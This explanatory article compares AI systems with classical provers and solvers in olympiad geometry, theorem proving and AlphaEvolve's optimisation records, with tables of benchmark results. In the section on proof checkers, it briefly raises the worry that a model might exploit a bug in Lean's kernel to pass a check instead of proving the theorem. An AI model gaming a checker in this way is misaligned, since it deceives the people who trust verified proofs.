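| 1–3 | 161 | 118 | 127 | 141 | 128 | 149 |
| 3–4 | 112 | 44 | 62 | 87 | 69 | 93 |
| 4–5 | 71 | 13 | 13 | 29 | 18 | 36 |
| 5–6 | 43 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| 6–7 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| All | 409 | 177 (43%) | 204 (50%) | 263 (64%) | 218 (53%) | 287 (70%) |

All the programs ran on a machine with 64 processor cores. AlphaGeometry also had an 80-gigabyte A100 graphics processor for its network, but HAGeo did not need a graphics processor. With 2,048 attempts, roughly as many times as AlphaGeometry ran its engine, random points beat AlphaGeometry only in the two easiest of the five groups, while HAGeo beat it in all of them. Even with 8,192 attempts, HAGeo solved only 9 of the 65 problems rated 5 or higher.

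### The engine changed too

We can't conclude from this table that AlphaGeometry's network was no better than chance, because the random points ran on a different engine. Duan and colleagues wrote their own, which took an average of 1.75 seconds on the 30 olympiad problems, compared with 42.77 for AlphaGeometry's. They also extended it to handle cases where two points turn out to be the same.

The extension allows a common proof technique. Suppose that lines a and b cross at X, and the goal is to show that X lies on a certain circle. It is often easier to construct a second point X′ where a meets the circle, prove that X′ also lies on b, and conclude that X and X′ are the same point. AlphaGeometry's engine cannot use this argument because it requires all points to be distinct. Chervonyi and colleagues, who built AlphaGeometry's successor, regard the missing ability as crucial for hard problems.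 On their own, the two engines solve 15 and 14 problems, but this comparison does not measure the extension's benefit because the diagrams lack added points such as X′.

Speed probably made little difference to the scores on the 30 problems. AlphaGeometry's 24 is its published score minus the faulty proof, and Trinh and colleagues used 10,000 CPU workers to get the published score. AlphaGeometry also made many more attempts per problem than HAGeo did. Random points still matched its score, so either a better engine can make up for poor suggestions, or AlphaGeometry's suggestions were not much better than random, or both.

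On the 409 problems, speed mattered more. To fit AlphaGeometry onto the 64-core machine, Duan and colleagues had it keep 16 partly built diagrams instead of 512. Trinh and colleagues had found that cutting the number to 8 lowered the score on the 30 problems from 25 to 21. Duan and colleagues also stopped every run of the engine after 60 seconds. AlphaGeometry's engine needed about 43 seconds for an average olympiad problem even with no extra points added, so the limit probably cut off many of its runs and few of HAGeo's.

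The comparison between HAGeo and random points is much better controlled, since both used the same engine and the same number of attempts. With 2,048 attempts, HAGeo's heuristics solved 59 more problems than random points did. Giving the random version four times as many attempts added only 14. So the choice of points matters a great deal, but this comparison doesn't show whether a network or a list of rules chooses them better.

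To find out, someone would have to run the same engine with no extra points, with random points, with HAGeo's heuristics and with a trained network. Each version should get the same number of engine runs in one trial and the same time on equally expensive hardware in another. The network would need retraining on that engine's proofs, because a point's usefulness depends on what the engine can deduce from it. Most of the test problems should be hard, since random points are already enough to solve four fifths of the easiest group.

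In *GenesisGeo*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote their own fast engine, added some rules to it, and trained a network on both text and drawings of the diagrams. Their system solved 29 of the 30 olympiad problems and 278 of the 409, while HAGeo's best scores were 28 and 287. The network therefore had no clear advantage over HAGeo's list of rules, although this comparison is rougher because the two programs used different engines and may have had different computing budgets.

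AlphaGeometry clearly needed something to suggest points, but these results make it doubtful that it needed a neural network for this. In January 2024, though, the network did enable it to solve problems that other available methods could not. Going by Sinha and colleagues' totals, there were six that neither Wu's method nor AlphaGeometry's own engine could solve, or five if the faulty proof was one of them. HAGeo appeared almost two years later, so it doesn't undo that achievement, but it does show that people could have achieved the same by writing better heuristics and a better engine.

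### AlphaGeometry2 and TongGeometry

The two best-known later systems both have larger networks and better engines than AlphaGeometry, so their scores also don't show whether it needed its network. The next table shows the results of removing the networks.

| System | 30 problems, engine alone | 30 problems, full system | Larger set, engine alone | Larger set, full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | 14 | 25 | 14 of 50 | 27 of 50 |
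| AlphaGeometry2 | 15 | 30 | 16 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
| TongGeometry | 18 | 30 | 101 of 225 | 183 of 225 |

AlphaGeometry2, Google DeepMind's successor, was part of a system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 IMO. It uses several language models based on Gemini, which run separate searches and share the facts that each search proves. Its new engine is over 300 times faster than the old one and can handle identical points. The 50 problems were translated from all the IMO's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, and an average gold medallist would solve 40.9 of them.

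Chervonyi and colleagues did not include random or heuristic points in their comparison, so the table shows only how much the system gains from having the network rather than no source of points at all. In their training results, a single network with the new engine solved 27 of the 50 problems after just 250 steps, as many as the full original AlphaGeometry system. With full training and a single search, it solved 38. About half of the improvement over the engine alone therefore came from a barely trained network. The other half took much more training, which suggests that well-chosen points matter more on the harder problems. The engine also limits what the system can solve, since two of the problems that AlphaGeometry2 failed to solve call for techniques, such as inversion, that its engine lacks.

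TongGeometry, from the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and Peking University, uses one network to suggest points and another to estimate how many steps remain to a proof. The preprint *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports that without the second network, the system solved 28 of the 30 olympiad problems and 177 of the 225 in the team's own set. It needed at most 38 minutes a problem on a machine with 32 processor cores and one consumer graphics card. According to the preprint, AlphaGeometry needed 246 cores and four graphics processors to stay under 90 minutes.

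On the 225 problems, TongGeometry's engine alone solved 101, while AlphaGeometry with its network solved 102. This supports the view that the engine matters a great deal. But adding TongGeometry's networks to the same engine solved another 82 problems, the largest such gain for any of these systems. The problem set somewhat favoured TongGeometry, because the researchers drew it from the collection whose statistics had guided the generation of TongGeometry's training data, although none of the 225 problems appeared in that data.

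TongGeometry also generated 6.7 billion problems. With help from two strong olympiad students, the researchers picked ten to submit to competitions. A Beijing contest used one, and an American contest shortlisted two. The preprint described the system as outperforming gold medallists. According to Peking University's *Chinese AI goes next level in geometry* (2026), the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2026 limits this claim to the 30 problems.

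General-purpose language models have been slower to replace the specialised networks. Adding GPT-4 to AlphaGeometry's engine in 2024 let it solve only one more problem. *Euclid-Omni* (2026) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash in the same role and found modest gains, mostly on problems that needed at most one extra point. *Dense Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning in a Unified Geometry State* (2026) reports that a system built on Anthropic's Claude, with no geometry training, solved 21 of the 30 problems, the same number as Wu's method combined with AlphaGeometry's engine. A general model does much better with a little specialised training. *Achieving Olympia-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao et al., 2026) trained one on 13,000 geometry examples and solved 44 of the 50 IMO problems, two more than AlphaGeometry2.

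### The people who translate the problems

Olympiad contestants read the problems in ordinary language, but people had to translate each one into a formal language for AlphaGeometry. They could do this for only about three quarters of the IMO's geometry problems. The 30 problems are those from 2000 to 2022 that could be translated. Of all the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, including those the language cannot express, AlphaGeometry solved 54% and AlphaGeometry2 solved 84%.

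Translation can also make a problem easier. In AlphaGeometry's language, a person may have to describe a circle through three points by first constructing its centre. If the original problem doesn't mention the centre, the translator has added a point that a contestant would have had to think of. Duan and colleagues noticed this and added the same points to HAGeo's version of each problem to keep the comparison fair. Translation can also lose details, as in a 2004 problem that requires a point between B and C, where AlphaGeometry proved only that the point lies on the line through them.

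Language models now do part of this work. When Duan and colleagues used GPT-4o to translate competition problems for HAGeo, fewer than 20% of the translations passed a numerical check, and people corrected the rest where they could. Chervonyi and colleagues had Gemini translate each problem five times and combine the results, which worked for 33 of the 44 IMO problems that their formal language could express. The harder problems also need a diagram with consistent coordinates, which generally took human help. Chervonyi and colleagues' automatic method found one for 43 of the 44 problems, each within an hour. Sicca and colleagues instead let a person draw the problem in GeoGebra, a program common in schools, and type in only the goal.

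## What had automated theorem provers done before language models?

Plane geometry suits classical provers unusually well because a short list of rules and some algebra cover most of it. Outside geometry, programs without neural networks had also settled questions that mathematicians had been unable to answer. Most of these programs were equational provers or satisfiability solvers. A third kind, the hammer, calls on the other two to fill gaps in larger proofs. All of them are limited by the exponential growth in possible lines of reasoning as proofs get longer, which *AI for Mathematics* (Ju and Dong, 2026) calls the combinatorial explosion.

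### Equational provers and the Robbins conjecture

An equational prover starts from a few equations and derives new ones by substituting them into each other. A problem from the 2001 Putnam Competition, the main mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, makes a short example. An operation ∘ obeys the law

(x ∘ y) ∘ x = y

for all x and y, and the task is to prove that v ∘ (u ∘ v) = u. The prover looks for a way to fit one copy of the law inside another. If it puts u ∘ v in place of x, and u in place of y, the law becomes

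((u ∘ v) ∘ u) ∘ (u ∘ v) = u

The first bracket, (u ∘ v) ∘ u, equals v by the original law. Replacing it with v gives v ∘ (u ∘ v) = u, which is the goal.

Most problems take many such steps. Each new equation can combine with all the earlier ones, so the program soon has far more equations than it can use. It therefore uses short equations to simplify long ones and throws away any that grow too long.

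In the 1930s Herbert Robbins, then at Harvard, asked whether three equations were enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". The first two say that the order and grouping of a sum don't matter. The third is

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

This is true if + means "or" and n means "not". Robbins asked whether every system that obeys the three equations must also obey the other laws of Boolean algebra. The logician Alfred Tarski worked on the question, put it in a book and gave it to students and visitors, but nobody could answer it.

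William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory wrote EQP, a prover that solved the Robbins problem. *EQP 0.9 Users' Guide* (McCune, 1997) explains that the program treats sums that differ only in order or grouping as the same, so it doesn't have to derive each rearrangement separately. According to a *New York Times* story quoted in the internet post *breakthrough in AI*, McCune gave EQP the problem on 2 October 1996 and had a proof on 10 October. The proof had 15 steps.

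People had made the problem easier before EQP worked on it. McCune's *Robbins Algebra Lemmas* (1996) credits Steve Winker with proving, in the early 1980s, that it would be enough to find two elements C and D for which n(C + D) = n(C). EQP still had to prove from the three equations that such elements exist.

The *Times* reported in December 1996 that the proof "would have been called creative if a human had thought of it", and that computers had previously proved only easy conjectures. Argonne National Laboratory's *Corrections and Comments on Robbins Story in the NY Times* objected that many of those earlier conjectures were quite difficult. So on the outcome reading, a machine had settled an open mathematical question by 1996 at the latest, without any learning.

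### Satisfiability solvers

A satisfiability solver, or SAT solver, answers questions that can be expressed as a finite number of yes-or-no choices. It makes one choice and works out everything that choice forces. When it reaches a contradiction, it identifies which choices caused it, records that combination as forbidden, and backs up. If it rules out every option, the record of its steps is a proof that no solution exists.

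The best-known example concerns Pythagorean triples, whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 for which a² + b² = c². The question is whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. For the solver, each number is a yes-or-no variable ("is it red?") and each triple adds two conditions: at least one of the three is red, and at least one is not. If the solver colours 3 and 4 red, 5 must be blue. If 12 is also blue, 13 must be red, because 5, 12 and 13 form another triple.

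In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for the numbers up to 7,825. The number of ways to colour 7,825 numbers has more than 2,300 digits, so no program could try them all. The researchers split the problem into about a million parts, then ran a solver on each, which took about two days on 800 processor cores. The proof filled 200 terabytes. No person could read it, so a separate program checked it. The proof does not show why the limit is 7,825.

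Heule and Manfred Scheucher used the same approach in 2024 on an old question in geometry. They proved that any 30 points in the plane, no three of them on a line, include six that form a convex hexagon with none of the other points inside. Mathematicians already knew of a set of 29 points with no such hexagon, so 30 is the smallest number that guarantees one. The computation took about 17,300 processor-hours. A mistake in translating the geometry into yes-or-no conditions would have invalidated the proof, so Heule and others then proved the translation correct in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

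### Hammers

Lean, Isabelle and Coq are *proof assistants*. People write a proof in the assistant's formal language, and the assistant accepts it only if every step follows. This is tedious because the steps have to be much smaller than in an ordinary proof. Tools called *hammers* try to fill in these small steps automatically.

The best-known hammer is Isabelle's Sledgehammer. Given a goal, it picks out a few hundred facts from Isabelle's library that look relevant. It translates the facts and the goal into the languages of several outside programs, including equational provers and SMT solvers, which are SAT solvers that can also handle arithmetic and similar theories. If one of them finds a proof, Sledgehammer notes which facts it used and rebuilds the proof inside Isabelle, so nobody has to trust the outside program. (Some versions rank the facts with simple statistics learned from earlier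 proofs, so even hammers are not always purely classical.)

Hammers are good at closing gaps of a few steps, and much worse at finding a whole proof. Two collections of formal problems let us compare them with learned provers. The easier one, miniF2F, has 488 problems from school mathematics and competitions, half of them reserved for testing. *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (Jiang, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) reported that Sledgehammer proved 10.4% of the test problems alone, and 20.9% with eleven of Isabelle's standard proof commands added. The other collection, PutnamBench, draws on the Putnam Competition and is much harder. *PutnamBench* (Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used it to test Sledgehammer, its Coq counterpart CoqHammer, and several systems based on language models.

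| Problems | Prover | Date | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | Sledgehammer | 2022 | 10.4% |
| miniF2F | Sledgehammer with standard commands | 2022 | 20.9% |
| miniF2F | Seed-Prover (learned, from ByteDance) | July 2025 | 99.6% |
| PutnamBench, Coq | CoqHammer | 2024 | 0 of 412 |
| PutnamBench, Isabelle | Sledgehammer | 2024 | 3 of 640 |
| PutnamBench, Isabelle | GPT-4 | 2024 | 1 of 640 |
| PutnamBench, Lean | Aleph Prover (learned) | January 2026 | 668 of 672 |
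| PutnamBench, Lean | Aleph Prover (learned) | August 2026 | 672 of 672 |

In 2024 a critic could have said that old software did better than GPT-4 on this benchmark. Sledgehammer alone solved three problems, all about a set with a single operation, like the Putnam problem above. The highest score in Isabelle was four, by a hybrid in which GPT-4 outlined a proof and Sledgehammer filled the gaps, and Sledgehammer could have solved two of those four by itself.

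By August 2026 that reply was no longer available. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) reports an average of just over six hours and $74 per problem, and $1,468.74 for the most expensive one. In January, when Aleph had solved all but four problems, Logical Intelligence gave an average cost of about $68. A hammer usually stops within a minute or so, so the budgets were very unequal, but extra time alone is unlikely to take a hammer from 3 problems to all of them.

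Learned provers rely on classical software too. GPT-4's one success in Lean was a problem from 1988, which asks for a proof that for all whole numbers a and b of at least 2, there are positive whole numbers x, y and z with

ab = xy + xz + yz + 1

GPT-4 proposed x = a − 1, y = b − 1 and z = 1. Lean's built-in procedures for algebra and inequalities then confirmed that these values work. AlphaGeometry also combines a model's suggestions with deduction by classical code.

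### Twenty-two million small theorems

The Equational Theories Project, which the mathematician Terence Tao started in September 2024, also studied sets with a single operation, called *magmas*. Participants took the 4,694 simplest laws that the operation could obey, such as x ∘ y = y ∘ x, and tried to determine for every ordered pair of different laws whether the first implies the second. By 14 April 2025 they had answered all 22,028,942 questions, with every answer checked in Lean, as Bolan, Breitner and colleagues report in *The Equational Theories Project* (2025).

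About 37% of the implications were true. Simple programs could prove many of them by checking the form of the law. For example, if a law says that x equals an expression that doesn't contain x, then every element equals the same thing, so the magma has only one element and obeys every law. Other implications followed from chaining ones already proved or from reversing the order of the operation. Only 10,657 of the 8.2 million true implications needed a direct proof, and classical provers could prove them all very quickly.

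Refuting an implication requires a magma that obeys the first law and breaks the second. Rock-paper-scissors, for example, refutes the claim that if order doesn't matter in an operation, grouping doesn't either. Let x ∘ y be the winner of x against y. Then x ∘ y always equals y ∘ x, but (rock ∘ paper) ∘ scissors is scissors, while rock ∘ (paper ∘ scissors) is rock. Programs refuted a large number of implications by checking small operation tables, like the one for this game, and many more with formulas such as x ∘ y = ax + by.

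People still had to resolve perhaps two dozen of the false implications, each of which needed its own delicate construction. The hardest took the participants several months, and its Lean proof is just over 4,000 lines long. Classical provers helped here too, by showing which simplifying assumptions were safe to make. One related question, about finite magmas only, remained open, along with its equivalent mirror image.

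Language models had only a minor role in the project. Tao wrote on his blog in December 2025 that the classical provers were far cheaper to run and already handled nearly all the implications that the models could. He added that the project had done most of its work in 2024, before the most capable models came out. Language models added almost no value for questions of this kind at that time.

### What no classical prover had done

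On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers written by an unreleased model. The papers concern 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems OpenAI had given the model, and these 372 come from most of the main areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases, and reports complete Lean proofs for 42%. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the average computing use as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

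One of the papers, which took more than the standard procedure, is about the Riemann zeta function. The points where this function equals zero determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, says that all the zeros with real part between 0 and 1 have real part ½. Before October, mathematicians had excluded zeros only from narrowing slivers at the edges of this region. The model proved, in 199 pages and in Lean, that no zero has a real part above ⅞, so the standard estimate for the number of primes below x is wrong by at most roughly x^(7/8). The full hypothesis would reduce this to roughly x^(1/2).

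Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had made with the company's model Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written in the language, according to Williams in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). There is no accompanying paper. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026).

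Alpöge had guided Claude for months, so Claude did not work alone. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. EQP also had human help from Winker's lemmas, but Winker had finished them before the program started.

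The third achievement is software verification. To prove that a program is free of a fault, someone has to state the property formally and then prove that it holds in every possible run. The classic example is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose verification in Isabelle took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases it found bugs and had to fix them first.

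The seL4 proof shows that the whole kernel behaves as its specification requires. The properties proved for the libraries are narrower. For example, one proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Because of this difference in scope, multiplying 123 by 20 does not give a valid estimate of the years of work Claude saved.

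### Where the objection from old software stops working

Critics can fairly say that older software already does quite a lot of theorem proving. Machines had settled open questions before the 2020s. The objection also applied to early scores on miniF2F, since Tsoukalas and colleagues point out that an SMT solver immediately solves many of its problems. It holds when the problem is compact: a few equations, a finite list of choices, or a gap of a few steps in a proof that someone else has planned.

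The Riemann hypothesis is not compact in any of these ways. A SAT solver can't take the problem as it stands, because the function has infinitely many zeros. A hammer could accept the statement, but it would have to get from existing facts to the conclusion in one short step. The known proof draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years, according to a mathematician quoted by Torres. In principle, a very simple classical program could have found a proof by listing every possible proof in order of length and checking each one. But the number of possible proofs grows so quickly with length that this is hopeless for anything much longer than a page, let alone 17 million lines.

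One also can't easily argue that the classical tools would have succeeded if people had tried them. The Riemann hypothesis carried a million-dollar prize, and mathematicians had had automated provers for seventy years. The seL4 team used one of the best-automated proof assistants of its day and still needed 20 person-years. These results therefore count as milestones on the added-value reading.

The critic may still be right about some of the results. Leech and colleagues classify 78 of OpenAI's 372 results as counterexamples, and where a counterexample is a small finite object, a SAT solver or another search program might have found it. Finding out would require trying each problem. Older tools may also have been able to prove some of the library properties. In 2003 a French program called Astrée automatically proved that 132,000 lines of flight-control code for the Airbus A340 could not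 cause certain run-time errors, including invalid memory accesses. But its developers had designed it for that kind of control program, whereas Claude worked on 123 libraries with different purposes. The strongest remaining claim is therefore the generality reading, which concerns the range of software that one general model can handle.

### What proof checkers still contribute

Nobody could have trusted the Riemann proof without classical software. Lean accepts a proof only after its *kernel*, a small handwritten program, has checked each step against fixed logical rules. The kernel applies the same rules whether a mathematician or a language model wrote the proof. Errors can get through without this check. OpenAI had to withdraw three papers from its release because of a sign error, and none of the three had a Lean proof.

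A checker can have bugs too. In *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), the Lean developer Joachim Breitner recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found some in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some people worried that a model might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, though Breitner has not seen one do so without being asked. He responded with a checker called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it can never accept a false statement if ordinary set theory is sound. An earlier version, which he had asked Claude to build, was too slow.

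Con-leche was ready just in time. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge's proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two tools had confirmed that it proves exactly the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, which experts had vetted. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, had then accepted the proof.

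The comparison with Mathlib matters because a checker can't verify that a formal statement means what its author intended. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a careless version of the theorem is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, although no one can prove it. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous, because a prover can prove it. While working on PutnamBench, Aleph found 28 problems whose formal version did not match the English one.

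The Lean code may also prove less than the paper it accompanies. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not even state the paper's main result, and OpenAI had not said that it did. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the Lean code covers only one corollary of the conjecture.

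Checking a statement is easy when Mathlib already contains all the definitions, as it did for the Riemann hypothesis. It is much harder for the classification of finite simple groups, for which the company Axiom announced a formal proof in 2026. Stating the theorem takes about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and as of November Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

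## Did standard solvers match the discoveries credited to AlphaEvolve?

Checking an answer is much easier in optimisation than in theorem proving. If someone claims to have fitted 26 circles into a square, a short program can confirm that none overlap and add up their radii. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, works on problems whose answers can be scored automatically in this way. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) reports that the system was tried on more than 50 mathematical problems, matching the best known answer on about 75% of them and beating it on about 20%. A month after the announcement, a company that sells optimisation software reported that its standard solver had beaten several of the new records.

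### A language model inside an evolutionary loop

The user supplies a scoring program and a first attempt at a solution, which can be very crude. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a program from a database of earlier attempts, plus a few others as inspiration.
2. A language model reads them and writes a change to the code.
3. The scoring program runs the new version and gives it a score.
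4. The new version goes into the database with its score.

AlphaEvolve is a hybrid system. Only the second step uses a learned model, a mixture of a fast Gemini model and a more capable one. The other steps are classical. The database follows an evolutionary algorithm that favours high scorers but keeps some variety, so that one early success doesn't crowd out every other approach.

On most of the mathematical problems, the programs in the database search for an answer rather than state one. Each gets a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) explain that one slow call to the language model can start a search through millions of candidates using little compute. These search programs are ordinary code with no learned components, so each record packing was found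 by a classical program that a language model had written. In AlphaGeometry, by contrast, a neural network takes part in every search.

### Writing the circle problem for a solver

In *Global Optimization for Combinatorial Geometry Problems Revisited in the Era of LLMs*, Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026) wrote three of AlphaEvolve's problems as nonlinear models. Such a model lists some unknown numbers, the conditions they must meet, and a quantity to maximize or minimize. The researchers gave the models to two unmodified general solvers, FICO's commercial Xpress and the open-source SCIP.

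For *n* circles in a square with sides of length 1, the unknowns are the centre (xᵢ, yᵢ) and the radius rᵢ of each circle. The solver has to maximise

r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

Every circle must lie inside the square:

rᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ and rᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ

No two circles may overlap, so the distance between their centres must be at least the sum of their radii. Squaring both sides avoids square roots:

(xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)² ≥ (rᵢ + rⱼ)²

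With 26 circles, the problem has 78 unknowns and 325 pairs of circles that must not overlap. It is difficult because many arrangements can't be improved by any small shift, even though a completely different arrangement would be better. A global solver looks for good arrangements from various starting points. It also divides the possible values into regions, calculates an upper limit on the total in each, and discards any region whose limit is below the best total found so far.

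The second problem is to place points so as to minimize the ratio of the largest distance between any two points to the smallest. The third is to pack hexagons of side length 1 into the smallest possible larger hexagon.

| Problem | Score | Earlier record | AlphaEvolve | Xpress or SCIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 circles in a square | sum of radii (higher is better) | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63592 |
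| 32 circles in a square | sum of radii (higher is better) | not given | 2.93794 | 2.93957 |
| 16 points in the plane | squared distance ratio (lower is better) | 12.89 | 12.88927 | 12.88924 |
| 14 points in space | squared distance ratio (lower is better) | 4.168 | 4.16585 | 4.16578 |
| 11 hexagons | side of outer hexagon (lower is better) | 3.9434 | 3.93010 | 3.92485 |
| 12 hexagons | side of outer hexagon (lower is better) | 4.0000 | 3.94192 | 3.94165 |

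The result for 26 circles comes from FICO's own June 2025 post, which announced that Xpress had surpassed AlphaEvolve. The other solver results are from the 2026 paper. Most of the solvers' leads over AlphaEvolve are tiny, but even a tie would have beaten the earlier records and shown that these improvements did not require a language model.

Two of the five authors, Timo Berthold and Imre Pólik, work for FICO, which is a reason to ask how the group chose its problems. They report on three out of more than 50, and all three are easy to write as short formulas. The affiliation is no reason to doubt the numbers, since the group checked every solution with AlphaEvolve's published checking code and anyone else can do the same.

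### The work that goes into the model

*Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems* (Berthold, Kamp and colleagues, May 2026), a larger study by the same group, reports 22 new records for packing regular polygons into other regular polygons and an improvement on a 1998 record for fitting 11 cubes into a larger cube. The solvers typically came within 1% of the best known result in about three seconds for circles in a square, and within 5% in about five minutes for polygons. These times exclude a preliminary search from random starting points.

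Nobody modified the solvers, but some of the models took a lot of work. Writing the circle model requires only the textbook definitions, while writing the polygon model takes some training in optimisation. The model for packing circles into an ellipse was new, and the group considers it the paper's main contribution to modelling.

Small changes to the model also had large effects. One version of the polygon model included a condition that the centres of any two polygons be at least a certain distance apart, which the rule against overlaps already implies. The solvers found a packing for 734 of 750 test cases with this condition and 416 without it. Another common trick, listing the polygons from left to right to avoid counting the same packing twice, gave worse packings in 539 cases.

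Solvers usually allow the conditions to be violated by around one part in a million, which can improve the score. When two records differ in the fifth decimal place, a slight overlap between circles could determine which one ranks higher. The group therefore tightened the conditions, then adjusted each solution until it passed a check that allowed no violations.

FICO's post also advertises that optimisation proves a solution is the best possible, or at least shows how far from the best it could be. For these packings the guarantee is weak. The areas of the circles cannot add up to more than the area of the square, so

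π(r₁² + … + rₙ²) ≤ 1

For a given total area, the sum of the radii is largest when all the circles are equal, which gives

r₁ + … + rₙ ≤ √(n/π)

For 32 circles this limit is about 3.19, and the solvers achieved 2.93957, so this argument does not rule out a packing up to 8.6% better. People derived the limit and added the area condition to the model. Without that condition, the solvers typically start from a limit of 16 and lower it gradually.

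A newer hybrid system has since matched the solvers on hexagons. In *ImprovEvolve* (Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2026), a language model writes three short routines, which create a starting packing, improve it and perturb it. A classical method called basin-hopping then alternates between perturbing and improving. The results for 11, 15, 17 and 23 hexagons agree with those in the May solver paper to four decimal places, and the result for 16 is slightly better. For 17 and 23, the system reached this agreement only after an expert edited the code, partly by replacing one standard optimisation routine with another. Two quite different methods have reached almost the same sizes, so there may be little left to gain on these problems.

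### Keeping the language model but not the evolution

The solver comparison replaces all of AlphaEvolve. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) instead kept a language model and replaced the evolutionary search with two simpler procedures. In the first, they asked the model for many programs independently, ran them all and kept the best. In the second, they asked for a batch, showed the model a random selection of the programs that had run without errors, and asked for another batch. Neither procedure uses scores to choose which programs to build on.

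AlphaEvolve's code is private, so the researchers compared these baselines with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system of the same type. They tested each method on nine AlphaEvolve problems, with a language model budget of $20 per problem. The repeated batches matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems, and the independent programs did so on four. The repeated batches also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four problems. The table shows four of the nine problems.

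| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent programs | Repeated batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 circles, sum of radii (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher is better) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

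The comparison with AlphaEvolve is rough because AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget, while the baselines used a newer version of Gemini. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem because of the cost.

On the uncertainty inequality, a problem from Fourier analysis, all four methods reached 0.3521. AlphaEvolve had lowered the record only slightly, from 0.3523. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, and the two baselines and ShinkaEvolve all reached 0.3482. The researchers' reformulation lowered the record by about twenty times as much as AlphaEvolve had.

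Hints in the prompt also helped. When the researchers supplied a function that calculates the largest possible radii for given centres, the independent programs reached 2.63598 on the circle problem, better than the 2.63592 from Xpress. Berthold and colleagues mention a similar case from OpenEvolve, another open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve. Its language model in effect found the classical approach by itself when it ended up writing the circle problem for a standard optimisation routine in SciPy, a widely used software library.

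These results shift much of the credit from the evolutionary algorithm to the language model and the people who formulated the problems, though less clearly on harder problems. The baselines reached only 438 spheres, compared with AlphaEvolve's 593, and either its evolutionary algorithm or its larger budget could explain the gap. The quality of the language model also matters more on hard problems. Georgiev and colleagues found that a cheap model could beat the published record on one inequality for a few dollars, but could not produce the most elaborate constructions for a harder problem about finite sets of points.

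### Forty-eight multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result led to a different argument, about a method that people had worked out by hand decades earlier. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices, which are square grids of 16 numbers, ordinarily takes 64 multiplications, four for each number in the answer. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using his method on both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) described this as an improvement on the best algorithm known "in this setting".

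Those last three words are important. *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, a post on a website for users of the algebra program Maple, points out that Winograd had a method with 48 multiplications in 1968 and that Waksman had one with 46 in 1970. Winograd's method depends on this identity:

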